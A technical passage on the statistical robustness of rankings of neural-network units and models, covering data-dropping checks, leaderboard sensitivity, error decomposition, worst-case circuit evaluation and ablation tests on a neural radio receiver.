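| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 0.69 |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 0.45 |

All three are below 0.7, the minimum that Cavus and colleagues suggest for a stable selection. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share six or seven neurons.

Correlation between neurons is a simpler explanation for this instability than a handful of influential questions, though those could also cause it. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. Training a separate probe for each unit avoids this, because near-duplicates get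 similar scores and neither excludes the other. The overlap figures are also rough, since they come from only five resamples.

### Language model leaderboards

The clearest evidence that a few data points can decide a ranking comes from language models. On Chatbot Arena, a user compares two anonymous answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a score θ and sets the probability that model i beats model j to

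1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

Removing a vote can shift all the scores, so Huang and colleagues used Broderick and colleagues' approximation to choose which votes to remove, then refitted the scores without them. They also removed a random 1% of the votes, 100 times for each dataset. They used two sports datasets for comparison.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Share | Leader unchanged in random trials |
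|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 100% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI votes | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench, AI votes | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 100% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 100% |
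| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 100% |

Removing the two most influential votes on Chatbot Arena changed which of two versions of GPT-4 came first. Random removal would rarely have revealed this sensitivity. In eight of the nine datasets, the leader stayed first in every random trial, even where a much smaller targeted removal replaced it. Ranking the models by confidence intervals helped only partly, since removing 29 human votes still changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena.

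MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. The judges can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also fairly robust when an AI model did the judging. The questions may matter more, or the benchmark may be robust because it covers only six models, which may be further apart in quality.

The leader is easier to replace when other models are close behind it. When Huang and colleagues removed every Chatbot Arena vote involving the second-placed model, the number of removals needed to replace the leader rose from 2 to 38. When they also removed the models in third to fifth place, it rose to 63. But 63 votes are still only about 0.1% of the total, so the closeness of the leading models explains part of the difference from MT-bench but probably not all of it.

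### Does a worst-case search always find something?

If two scores are close enough, removing a few inputs will always reverse their order, even when nothing is wrong with the data. Broderick and colleagues show how close they have to be. For a mean paired difference with fixed probes, removing a fraction α of the inputs reverses the order roughly when

gap / standard deviation of d(i) < T(α)

where T(α) depends on the shape of the distribution and can't exceed √(α(1 − α)). At α = 1%, T is about 0.027 for Gaussian differences and at most about 0.1. It reaches the maximum when all the removed inputs have the same difference, as the ten hard inputs do in the comparison of A and B. A very heavy-tailed distribution has a smaller T, so outliers make a ranking fragile mainly by increasing the standard deviation.

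By the usual standard, a gap is statistically significant when the same ratio exceeds 1.96/√N, which is 0.062 for 1,000 inputs and 0.006 for 100,000. If the differences are Gaussian and there are fewer than about 5,000 inputs, removing 1% of them can't reverse a significant gap. In larger test sets it can, even without outliers or faulty labels, so a short list of decisive inputs isn't evidence that those inputs are bad.

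The investigator also needs to know how many removals ordinary data would require. For A and B, the gap is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the differences is 24.9. If the differences were Gaussian with these values, reversing the order would take about eight removals, compared with three in the example. The order therefore depends on fewer inputs than usual, though it would be fragile even with Gaussian differences. The comparison understates how unusual the example is, because the ten hard inputs inflate the standard deviation, which lowers the number of removals expected for Gaussian data.

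*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) turns this idea into a formal test for least-squares regression. It derives the distribution of the largest influence a set of observations would have under natural sampling variation, so an investigator can test whether the observed influence is excessive. This distribution is heavy-tailed when the data are heavy-tailed and the set has a fixed size, and it has lighter tails when the data are light-tailed or the set grows with the sample. A mean is the simplest least-squares estimate, so the same reasoning should apply to the mean of paired differences.

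When two scores are far apart, the search finds no small set of inputs whose removal reverses their order. In the receiver, channel 57's MSE is about ten times channel 20's, so the paired differences add up to about 90% of channel 57's total error. If channel 57 is typical of its layer, its largest error is about 1% of that total, and at least 90 signals would have to be removed before the order could reverse. If its largest 1,000 errors make up less than 90% of the total, more than 1,000 signals would have to be removed. Neighbouring channels in the middle of the ranking may be much easier to swap, but checking this would require the per-input errors, which are unpublished.

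Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding fragile results and recommend treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations. For A and B, that means reporting that B has the lower average error on this test set and that ten inputs are responsible for its lead. Deleting three of the ten and ranking A first would be unjustified, because the search selected those three for their effect on the ranking, and they may have nothing wrong with them.

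## Finding out what the influential inputs are

The data-dropping check finds the inputs that decide the order of two units, but it doesn't explain why they have so much effect. The reason determines what to do with them. A mislabeled signal needs a new label, while a rare but genuine one belongs in the test set.

| Cause | Typical evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label or corrupted input | Good probes on many units agree with each other but not with the label, and the original record confirms a fault | Correct the input, or remove it for every unit |
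| Failed probe | The error disappears with new seeds, a different probe or more training examples | Retrain the probes for every unit |
| Range of the property that is hard for every unit | All units have larger errors at the same true values | Keep the inputs and report the error by range |
| Rare group that one unit handles differently | One unit fails repeatedly on similar inputs, including new ones, and the others do not | Keep the inputs and report the group separately |
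| Chance | No pattern survives new seeds or fresh inputs | Keep the inputs and report the order as uncertain |

The size of an error does not show its cause. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) tested 13 methods that score how hard each training example is for a classifier. They created eight kinds of difficulty artificially, so they knew which examples were hard and why. The methods found random wrong labels and unrelated images much more easily than plausible wrong labels and unusual views of ordinary objects. Seedat and colleagues note that no such score can identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains. The methods also became less reliable as the proportion of hard examples grew, which is a concern for the receiver because about 31% of its signals supply most of the error.

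They also distinguish inputs that the normal process could never generate from those it generates only rarely. Inputs of the first kind, such as a recording from a disconnected antenna, are probably errors and may need to be filtered out. Inputs of the second kind, such as a signal from a fast-moving phone with unusually long echoes, are valid, and an investigator may need to collect more of them.

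### A procedure

1. Take the inputs from the data-dropping check and add an equal number drawn at random from the rest of the test set.
2. Count how many of the influential inputs fall in each cross-validation fold. A cluster in one fold suggests that its probe trained badly.
3. Split the table of errors into an input effect, a unit effect and a remainder.
4. Retrain the probes with new seeds and see whether the large remainders return.
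5. Plot each unit's error against the true value of the property.
6. Have someone examine the inputs and labels without knowing which are influential and which are random.
7. Use half of the test set to look for attributes that the influential inputs share.
8. Test any pattern on the other half or on new inputs.

### Shared difficulty and unit-specific failure

Every entry in the table of errors is the sum of four parts:

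e(i,u) = overall mean + input effect + unit effect + remainder

The input effect is the average error on input i across all units, minus the overall mean. The unit effect is the unit's MSE minus the overall mean. The remainder is what is left of the error after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. The next table splits the errors this way for three invented units and four inputs, with errors in dB².

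| Input | Unit J | Unit K | Unit L | Mean | Input effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | −13 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | −12 |
| 3 | 40 | 42 | 41 | 41 | +25 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| **Mean** | 12 | 14 | 22 | 16 | |
| **Unit effect** | −4 | −2 | +6 | | |

Input 3 is hard for all three units, so its input effect is large, but its remainders are only 3, 3 and −6. Input 4 has an input effect of zero because L's failure and the other units' success average out. Its remainders are −9, −9 and 18, which show that the failure is specific to L.

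Only the remainder can give an input more than its even share of influence on the ranking. When one unit's error is subtracted from another's, the overall mean and the input effect cancel:

paired difference = difference in unit effects + difference in remainders

Removing input 3 lowers all three averages by at least 6 dB² but leaves the order J, K, L unchanged. Removing input 4 changes the averages to 15, 17 and 16 dB² and puts L ahead of K.

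A single extreme entry also distorts the means used to find it. L appears to do better than expected on the first three inputs, with a remainder of −6 on each, only because its failure on input 4 raised its average error. To avoid this, we can subtract each row's median, then each column's median, and repeat until nothing changes. In this example, this leaves a remainder of 36 for L on input 4 and zero everywhere else.

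The additive split can mislead when one unit's errors are a multiple of another's, as they may be for channels 20 and 57 in the receiver. Suppose two units have errors of 1 and 10 dB² on an easy input and 10 and 100 dB² on a hard one. Both errors are ten times as large on the hard input, yet every remainder is 20.25 dB² in size. Taking logarithms before the split makes every remainder zero. Logarithms are better for diagnosing the cause, but the effect on the ranking still depends on the original errors. Logarithms also exaggerate near-perfect predictions, so it helps to average each input's error over several seeds before taking them.

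The split would show whether the 1,000 worst signals are largely the same for every channel in the receiver's B1-PRE layer. Tuononen and colleagues suggested further analysis of the signals that dominate the averages but did not identify those signals.

### Failures that come from chance

With one trained probe per unit, the remainder mixes real differences between units with random variation from training. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, measured how large that random variation can be. They trained 50 copies of BERT, an early language model, at each of five sizes and recorded whether each copy answered each test input correctly. In one comparison, two copies of the same size, differing only in the random seed for the last stage of training, disagreed on about 8% of inputs, although their overall accuracies differed by only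 0.1 percentage points.

To measure the effect of chance, Zhong and colleagues formed two mixed groups, each containing half of the smallest models and half of the largest. Any difference between these groups must come from chance, because they have the same mix of model sizes. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest models beat the largest by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of inputs. The first mixed group beat the second by that much on only 0.35%. The largest models were therefore worse on at least about 3.9% of inputs, despite being 10 percentage points more accurate overall.

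The same test works for probes. If two units have ten probes each, the investigator can put five from each unit in one group and the rest in the other, then compare the groups' average errors on each input. A real difference between the units should be larger than the differences between the mixed groups. For inputs chosen because their errors were extreme, the investigator should also measure the errors again with new seeds. Some of those errors will have been large partly by chance, and they will tend to be smaller the second time.

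### Error against the true value

For the receiver, this plot shows squared error against the true SNR, from −10 to 25 dB. Each unit has a curve showing its average error in each 5 dB band. If all the curves rise in the same band, SNRs in that band are hard to predict from any of the units. If only one curve rises, either that unit contains less information about those SNRs or its probe has failed there.

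High SNRs could be hard for a probe because it has to distinguish between very small amounts of noise. Above 20 dB, the noise has less than 1% of the signal's power.

Errors can also grow towards both ends of the range simply because an uncertain probe predicts values close to the mean. Suppose a probe's predictions lie a quarter of the way from the true SNR towards the mean of 7.5 dB, with random scatter that has a variance of 19 dB² at every SNR. The expected squared error is

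(0.25 × distance from the mean)² + 19

This is 19 dB² in the middle of the range and about 38 dB² at either end, so the error doubles at the ends even if the signals there are no harder to predict. A plot of the signed error helps separate the two effects, because predictions pulled towards the mean are too high at low SNRs and too low at high ones, while scatter produces errors in both directions.

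A reference method can show whether an input is hard for any method or only for the network. Tuononen, Penttinen and Hautamäki (2025), in *Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions*, compared DeepRx with a conventional receiver that had perfect knowledge of the radio channel, which no real receiver has. They ranked signals by the relative gap

(DeepRx's bit error rate − reference bit error rate) / reference bit error rate

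The gap is the difference between DeepRx's error rate and the reference's, divided by the reference's. If the reference gets 10% of the bits wrong and DeepRx gets 11% wrong, the gap is 0.1. If the rates are 1% and 3%, the gap is 2, so the second signal is the better candidate for a fault in the network, even though its error rate is lower. The list included only signals on which the reference got at least 0.1% of the bits wrong, which keeps signals with very low reference error rates from dominating it. For SNR probes, an estimator that knows every transmitted symbol could serve as the reference.

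They then briefly trained DeepRx further on the training signals they estimated would help most with the worst case. This closed 48% of the gap for that signal, compared with 14% for randomly chosen training signals. When they targeted several bad signals at once, choosing training signals this way did no better than choosing them at random. The bad signals may have been hard for different reasons, though they did not test this.

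### Comparing the worst inputs with random ones

Almost any dataset contains some odd inputs and wrong labels, so finding a few among the worst inputs proves little without checking how common they are in the rest of the dataset. Zhong and colleagues made this comparison for inputs that the smallest BERT models almost always got right and the largest almost always got wrong. For each of three tasks, one of the researchers judged 100 inputs without knowing whether each came from this group or from the rest of the dataset, which were equally likely.

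| Task | Wrong labels, worst group | Wrong labels, other inputs | Debatable labels, worst group | Debatable labels, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 9% | 5% | 17% | 5% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 10% | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| Whether two questions are duplicates | 10% | 1% | 26% | 10% |

Wrong and debatable labels were more common in the worst group in all three tasks. But with about 50 inputs in each group, the difference between 9% and 5% is only about two inputs. Between 55% and 66% of the worst inputs had clearly correct labels, so labelling errors explain only part of the large models' failures. Zhong and colleagues read the correctly labelled cases but couldn't find a pattern in them.

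Wrong labels are unlikely in simulated radio signals, because the simulator sets the SNR. In real recordings the SNR comes from a measurement, which can be wrong. If probes on most units predict about 15 dB and the label is −5 dB, the label is suspect. If the predictions are widely scattered, the signal is more likely to be hard to read. Agreement alone does not prove that the label is wrong, because all the probes depend on the same received signal and interference in it could distort all their predictions, so the investigator still needs to check the original measurement.

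### Finding the groups that drive a difference

Reading individual inputs works badly when the cause is a mild difference spread over thousands of them. Comparing groups can reveal such a difference, because the gap between two units' MSEs is a weighted sum over non-overlapping groups:

gap = sum of (group's share of inputs × group's mean paired difference)

In the earlier comparison of A and B on 1,000 inputs, the ten hard inputs contribute 1% × 248 = 2.48 dB² to B's lead. The other 990 contribute 99% × (−2) = −1.98 dB², and the two contributions add up to the gap of 0.5 dB². For the receiver, the groups could be ranges of SNR, delay spread or speed.

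In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) used groups of words to explain a trend across 17 language models. Larger models predicted the next word better, but their surprisal predicted people's reading times less well. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word, and researchers use it to predict reading times because people tend to read surprising words more slowly.

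For each language model, Oh and Schuler fitted a regression that predicted reading times from surprisal and other variables, and recorded its error on every data point. They labelled the words by part of speech, position in the sentence structure and whether they belonged to a name. For each subset of words that contained more than 1% of the data, they fitted a line relating its mean squared error to how well the language models predicted text. They picked the subset whose error grew fastest as the models improved, removed it and repeated the search.

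Names were among the top two subsets in both datasets and for all three families of language models. Oh and Schuler then separated predictions that were too low from those that were too high. For names, the error grew with model size because the predicted reading times were too short. A large model easily predicts "Presley" after "Elvis", but in earlier experiments people took longer to read names than common nouns. For modal verbs such as "would", the predicted times were too long, increasingly so for larger models. Surprisal on these words differed little between the language models, but it had more weight in the regressions for larger models.

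A subset's contribution to the overall trend depends on its number of data points as well as its slope, so the subset with the steepest trend may not contribute the most. Multiplying each subset's slope by its share of the data would correct for this.

Oh and Schuler searched for subsets in only half of each dataset and reserved the other half for testing statistical significance. The subsets they found are therefore hypotheses, although the result for names is more credible because it appeared in two datasets.

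Fresh data matter because a few examples nearly always have something in common. Suppose every signal has 20 independent yes-or-no attributes, each true for half of all signals. In a random set of ten signals, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one attribute is true for eight or more of them. Someone looking for a theme will therefore usually find one, even if the ten signals are an ordinary sample.

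A simulator makes it easy to check a suspected cause. If long echoes seem to cause one channel's failures, the investigator can generate 1,000 new signals with long echoes and 1,000 with short ones, keep the other settings the same, and run the saved probes on both sets.

### Worst cases for three language-model circuits

A tail can contain useful evidence even when it barely affects the average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied three circuits, which are subsets of a language model's components that earlier researchers proposed as explanations of how the model performs a task. If an explanation is right, the circuit should produce the same output as the full model.

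To test this, they ran the model on a prompt but replaced the contributions from outside the circuit with those from another prompt. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this output and the full model's. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, which gave a million pairs.

| Task | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
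| Name the person who receives an object (indirect object) | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation (docstring) | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Complete a date range with a later year (greater-than) | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

For the indirect-object task, the mean and median are nearly equal. The ten worst pairs account for less than 0.003% of the total divergence, so removing them would barely change either figure. But in eight of the ten, the full model named the right person while the circuit's most likely answer was "them".

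Four of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss and two a necklace, which led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The ten examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because all four kisses come from the same sentence, paired with different replacement prompts. The list contains only six different sentences, three with a kiss or necklace and three with a basketball. The dataset has eight equally common objects, so six sentences chosen at random would include three or more with a kiss or necklace about 17% of the time. A ring, another of the eight objects, is arguably just as romantic but appears in none of the ten worst pairs.

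Their further checks gave better evidence. When they grouped all the pairs by object, kisses and necklaces had especially high divergences in the tail, though some other objects and combinations of object and place also did badly. They then repeated the test with replacement prompts that kept the original object and place. The mean divergence fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. Seven of the ten worst pairs from this version involved a kiss or a necklace, and all ten sentences were different. The theme therefore seems real, but it does not cover every failure, and they have not found the mechanism behind it.

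The other two tasks also show why a theme in the worst cases needs checking. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared the same replacement prompt, and in those pairs the circuit wrongly answered "file", a parameter from that prompt. But when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the docstring inputs, they could not confirm any explanation for the bad cases. For the greater-than task, the worst prompts had late years such as 1694, which leave few valid answers, while the replacement prompts had early years, which allow nearly all answers. This explanation could have been predicted, and the grouped data supported it.

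### How many inputs a high percentile needs

The maximum depends on a single input and tends to rise as the test set grows. A high percentile is a steadier measure of the tail, but its estimate can be too low if the sample happens to contain few bad cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a rule for calculating a safe upper bound on the p-th percentile, with p written as a fraction. They draw n independent inputs, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and use the error in position (p + ε)n, rounded up, as the bound. The small margin ε makes the bound more cautious.

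The bound is too low only if at least that many of the n errors fall below the true percentile. Each error does so with probability p, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

probability that the bound holds = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1)

| Percentile | Margin ε | Confidence | Inputs needed | Error to use as the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.01 | 95% | 1,282 | 52nd largest |
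| 99th | 0.005 | 95% | 1,049 | 6th largest |

The 99th percentile needs fewer inputs here only because its margin is larger relative to the tail, at half of the remaining 1%, compared with a fifth of the remaining 5% for the 95th percentile. The receiver's test set of roughly 3,200 signals is large enough for either row. For the 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence, the rule requires 31,236 inputs.

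The rule assumes that inputs are independent, but the million pairs in the circuit study reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacements. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest treating them as 1,000 samples. This gives a confidence of about 92% for the 95th percentile and 93% for the 99th, with the margins in the table.

### When to remove an input

An investigator should remove an input only because of a fault that would disqualify it regardless of which unit it favoured. A large error or an effect on the ranking is a reason to examine an input, but not in itself a reason to remove it.

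Removing each unit's own worst inputs is particularly risky. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, studied the equivalent practice in psychology, removing outliers separately from each experimental condition, and found that it unacceptably increases false positives. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a commentary on his article, defends separate removal where a common threshold would worsen selection bias, and argues that the right rule depends on how the data arise. In a table of probe errors, every unit receives the same inputs, so a corrupted signal affects all of them and should be removed for all of them. If only one unit's probe has failed, retraining that probe is better than removing inputs.

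A rule that treats all units alike can still change the ranking for a bad reason. In the example with J, K and L, suppose the investigator drops every input on which any unit's error exceeds 30 dB². This removes inputs 3 and 4 and leaves averages of 2.5 dB² for J, 4.5 dB² for K and 3.5 dB² for L, so L moves ahead of K. The investigator has discarded L's failure on input 4 without checking whether it was real.

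Checking for faults can introduce bias too. If an investigator looks for wrong labels only among the inputs that count against a favoured unit, the corrections will mostly help that unit, while errors in its favour will remain. Checking a random sample as well shows how common such faults are in the rest of the data. If they are common, the investigator should check the whole test set. The investigator should also report the ranking before and after the corrections, with the reason for each removal.

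## Checking the ranking by removing units

Researchers test whether a network relies on a unit by overwriting the unit's activations and measuring how much worse the network does at its own task. This test is needed because a ranking can pass every check on its inputs and still not identify the units the network relies on, since the network may not use the information that a probe finds.

### Why prediction error does not measure use

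A unit can predict a property well and have no effect on the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and compute separate activations for each one. In the final layer, a probe could predict the count from the activations of patches that contained an object, but changing those activations did not affect the answer, probably because the network had already stopped passing information from the patches to the part that produces the answer.

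In the middle layers, by contrast, object patches influenced the answer even though a probe predicted the count poorly from them. A patch can contribute to a count by showing that an object is present, without containing the total.

No probe could predict delay spread, although the receiver handles it. The receiver may undo echoes by correcting the signal at each frequency, which doesn't require summarising them as a single delay spread. An engineer who removed the channels with the highest delay-spread error might therefore remove the ones that correct for echoes.

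A probe can also succeed by using something that only correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency and part of speech. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features that both the probe and the model used from those that only the probe used. Removing the shared features changed the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

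Removing a unit may have little effect because another unit carries the same information. For example, if a later layer uses the larger of two identical activations, removing either one has no effect, but removing both takes the information away from the layer. So a small effect from removing one unit doesn't show that the network can do without the information it carries.

### How ablation works

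Ablation means replacing a unit's activations with values that do not depend on the current input. It produces a table with the same layout as the table of errors:

1. Run the network on a held-out input and record its loss.
2. Run it again on the same input, replacing the unit's activations at the point where the probe read them.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second.
4. Repeat for every input and unit.

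The effect of unit u on input i is

Δ(i,u) = loss on i with u replaced − ordinary loss on i

A positive value means the unit was helping. For the receiver, the loss on one bit is −ln p, where p is the probability the receiver gives to the correct value, and the loss on a signal is the average over its data bits. Investigators should also record the bit error rate, but the loss is more sensitive because it rises even when the receiver still gets a bit right but gives the correct value a lower probability. This matters because the error-correcting decoder uses those probabilities.

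Step 2 is easy to get wrong. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a mismatch in the last layer of one language model, where the probe read the activations after a normalisation step but the ablation changed them before it. For B1-PRE in the receiver, the replacement has to come after the ReLU.

| Replacement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Simple, and resembles deleting the unit | Zero may be an unusual value that disrupts later layers |
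| Mean over many inputs | Keeps the unit's usual level | The mean may be a value the unit never takes |
| Activations from another input | Uses values that really occur | The result depends on the other input, so it needs several draws |

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zero ablation often gives noisy results because of such disruptions. The problem is worst for a unit that hardly varies. Suppose a channel outputs 10 on every signal and the next layer subtracts 10. No probe can predict anything from this channel, so it ranks last, but setting it to zero shifts the next layer's result by 10. Replacing it with its mean changes nothing, so an engineer could delete the channel and add the constant to the next layer's bias.

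The choice between zero and mean ablation often matters less in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports correlations between 0.80 and 0.98 for the accuracy drops under the two methods when groups of neurons were removed from language models. The choice mattered more for two Llama models, where the neurons selected by one method scored 0.49 and 0.48 on a measure of necessity under zero ablation, but only 0.36 and 0.39 under mean ablation.

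Replacing a channel's activations with those from another input can also test whether the receiver uses a particular property of the signal, such as its SNR. An investigator can take the replacement activations first from a signal with the same SNR, then from one with a very different SNR. If the second replacement worsens performance more, the receiver probably uses the channel's information about SNR, or about something that varies with it.

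### Testing channels 46 and 57

The probes predicted SNR unusually badly from channels 46 and 57 of B1-PRE. Tuononen and colleagues concluded that these channels do not help with SNR processing and that it "may be possible to remove these channels without negatively affecting performance". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the receiver's task is to recover bits. A channel could contain no information about the noise level and still help identify the transmitted symbols.

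Tuononen and colleagues did not report removing the channels, and there appears to be no published test of this as of October 2026. Their 2025 follow-up again mentions pruning as a possible use of the method but says they did not explore it experimentally. When they later fine-tuned DeepRx, they studied which training signals to use and did not examine which channels to remove.

The investigator would first replace each channel separately, then both together. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate ones, each channel was probably compensating when only the other was replaced. The investigator should decide in advance how much added loss is acceptable. To support removal, the whole 95% interval for the added loss should lie below that limit. A statistically non-significant result is not enough, because it could come from testing too few signals.

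The comparison with other channels matters just as much, because neural receivers can lose many weights without much harm. In *Floating-Point Microformat Quantization and Pruning for Efficient MU-MIMO Neural Receivers* (2026), setting half of the eligible weights in a different receiver to zero changed the signal strength needed to reach a target error rate by at most 0.13 dB when the weights were 8-bit. Removing two channels out of 64 could therefore be harmless whichever two they were. With 4-bit integer weights, the same pruning raised the required signal strength by about 1 to 1.3 dB, so the test should use the number format of the final product.

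B1-PRE has only 2,016 pairs of channels, so every pair can be tested. If removing channels 46 and 57 does about as much damage as removing a typical pair, the probes' ranking has not helped find removable channels. A broader test would compare each channel's probe error with its ablation effect across all 64 channels. If the ranking is a good guide to pruning, channels with higher errors should tend to have smaller effects.

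Ablating a channel at B1-PRE also doesn't remove it completely, because the residual connection still carries the channel's values from before the ReLU around the first block. These include negative values, which the probe never receives. Deleting the channel everywhere would remove this path too, and could do more harm than the ablation does.

Removing the channels only at B1-PRE would save little. In the design that Tuononen and colleagues describe in the follow-up, the next convolution applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel and then mixes the 64 results. It has 64 × 9 + 64 × 64 = 4,672 weights, not counting biases. Removing two input channels eliminates 146 of these weights, or about 3%.

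Ablation shows whether the trained receiver uses the channels, while retraining shows whether a receiver can learn to work without them. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning could not repair the damage from removing the largest 10% of weights in image classifiers. Most of the difficulty came from the top 0.1%, and fine-tuning fully restored performance when the researchers removed other parts of that 10%. These were individual weights, so the result may not apply to whole channels. For a fair comparison, the intact receiver and receivers with randomly chosen pairs removed should get the same extra training.

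### Effects on a few inputs

An ablation effect is usually an average over inputs, so, like an average prediction error, it can hide large differences between inputs. The following table compares three invented units with the same mean effect. Removing P raises the loss by 5 on 1% of inputs and doesn't change it on the rest. Removing Q raises it by 0.05 on every input. Removing R raises it by 1.05 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.95 on the other half.

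| Measure | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Median effect | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Largest effect | 5 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Share of absolute effect from the top 1% of inputs | 100% | 1% | 1% |

If the network makes one prediction per input and its loss is −ln p, a loss increase of 5 divides the probability of the correct answer by about 148, while an increase of 0.05 lowers it by about 5%. P is therefore essential on a few inputs, and Q makes a slight difference on all of them. R has large effects that nearly cancel when averaged, so the report should also include the mean absolute effect.

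As with rare probe failures, a small test set can miss P's effect. A random sample of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of including none of the affected ones. With 3,200 inputs, about 32 would be affected, and the standard error of the mean effect would be about 0.009.

In the receiver, a channel might matter only at high SNR, where bit errors are already rare. Suppose removing it doubles the bit error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% on signals above 20 dB and changes nothing else. These signals make up a seventh of the data if SNR is uniform, so the overall rate rises by about 0.014 percentage points. The bit error rate averages 5.7% in one large group of the follow-up's simulated signals, so such a small change would be easy to overlook. Reporting the effect separately for each 5 dB band would reveal it.

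### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its highest activations

Many methods for explaining neurons look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. To see how much of a neuron's effect this covers, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn. They defined a channel's impact on one image as

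impact = ½ × (correct answers lost / total correct answers + loss added / total loss)

The numerators cover that image, and the denominators cover the whole dataset. The researchers sorted the images from strongest to weakest activation of the channel, added up the absolute impacts in that order, and divided by the total. The table gives averages over channels.

| Images with the highest activations | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels |
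|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 0.2% of images corresponds to the 100 images that one popular explanation method examines. Each has nearly eight times the average impact, but together they account for only 1.5% of the total. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that an explanation must cover a neuron's whole range of activations.

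They also describe a neuron's impact as spread quite evenly across all inputs, but the table can't establish this. It sorts images by activation, and the images with the largest impact may have ordinary activations. If the 1% of inputs that unit P affects were scattered at random through its range of activations, the top 10% of activations would supply about 10% of its impact. The impact would then look evenly spread, although 99% of inputs contribute nothing to it. Sorting the images by the size of the impact would show how evenly it is spread.

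Later work on language models found neurons that mainly affect predictions on particular kinds of input. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) replaced neurons with their mean activations and recorded the absolute change in loss on each token (a word or part of a word). Most neurons had almost no effect, but a small group had large effects on rare tokens. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) searched for such neurons using 25,088 tokens, and focused on rare tokens because an ordinary sample would contain few of them.

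Ranking by an average can miss neurons of this kind. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), researchers switched off 28 of a language model's neurons, about 0.006%. Performance barely changed when they chose the neurons with the highest average impact scores or chose neurons at random. It fell by 17.8% when they chose the neurons whose scores differed most between a sentence-completion test and random text.

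### Rankings by probe and rankings by intervention

Antverg and Belinkov tested directly whether the neurons best for prediction are also the ones a language model uses. They had already shown that a strong probe can make a bad ranking look good. One of their two probes, which assumed Gaussian activations, was often more accurate but also better at learning random labels. Some of its accuracy therefore came from memorising words rather than from a good ranking.

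They then changed the top-ranked neurons directly, without using the probes. In most cases, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. Testing one neuron at a time would presumably have shown almost no effect.

Shifting the neurons towards a different value of the attribute worked much better. To turn a masculine Spanish word into a feminine one, they moved each chosen neuron's activation in the direction of its average on feminine words. They counted an output as a success if only the word's gender changed.

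| Change to 50 neurons, Spanish gender, layer 2 | Wrong words | Same word, different gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shift towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

The Gaussian probe's ranking was the best of three for predicting attributes from small sets of neurons, but in the main model it was generally the worst for changing those attributes. The most effective ranking ordered neurons by how much their average activation differed between values of the attribute, without using a probe.

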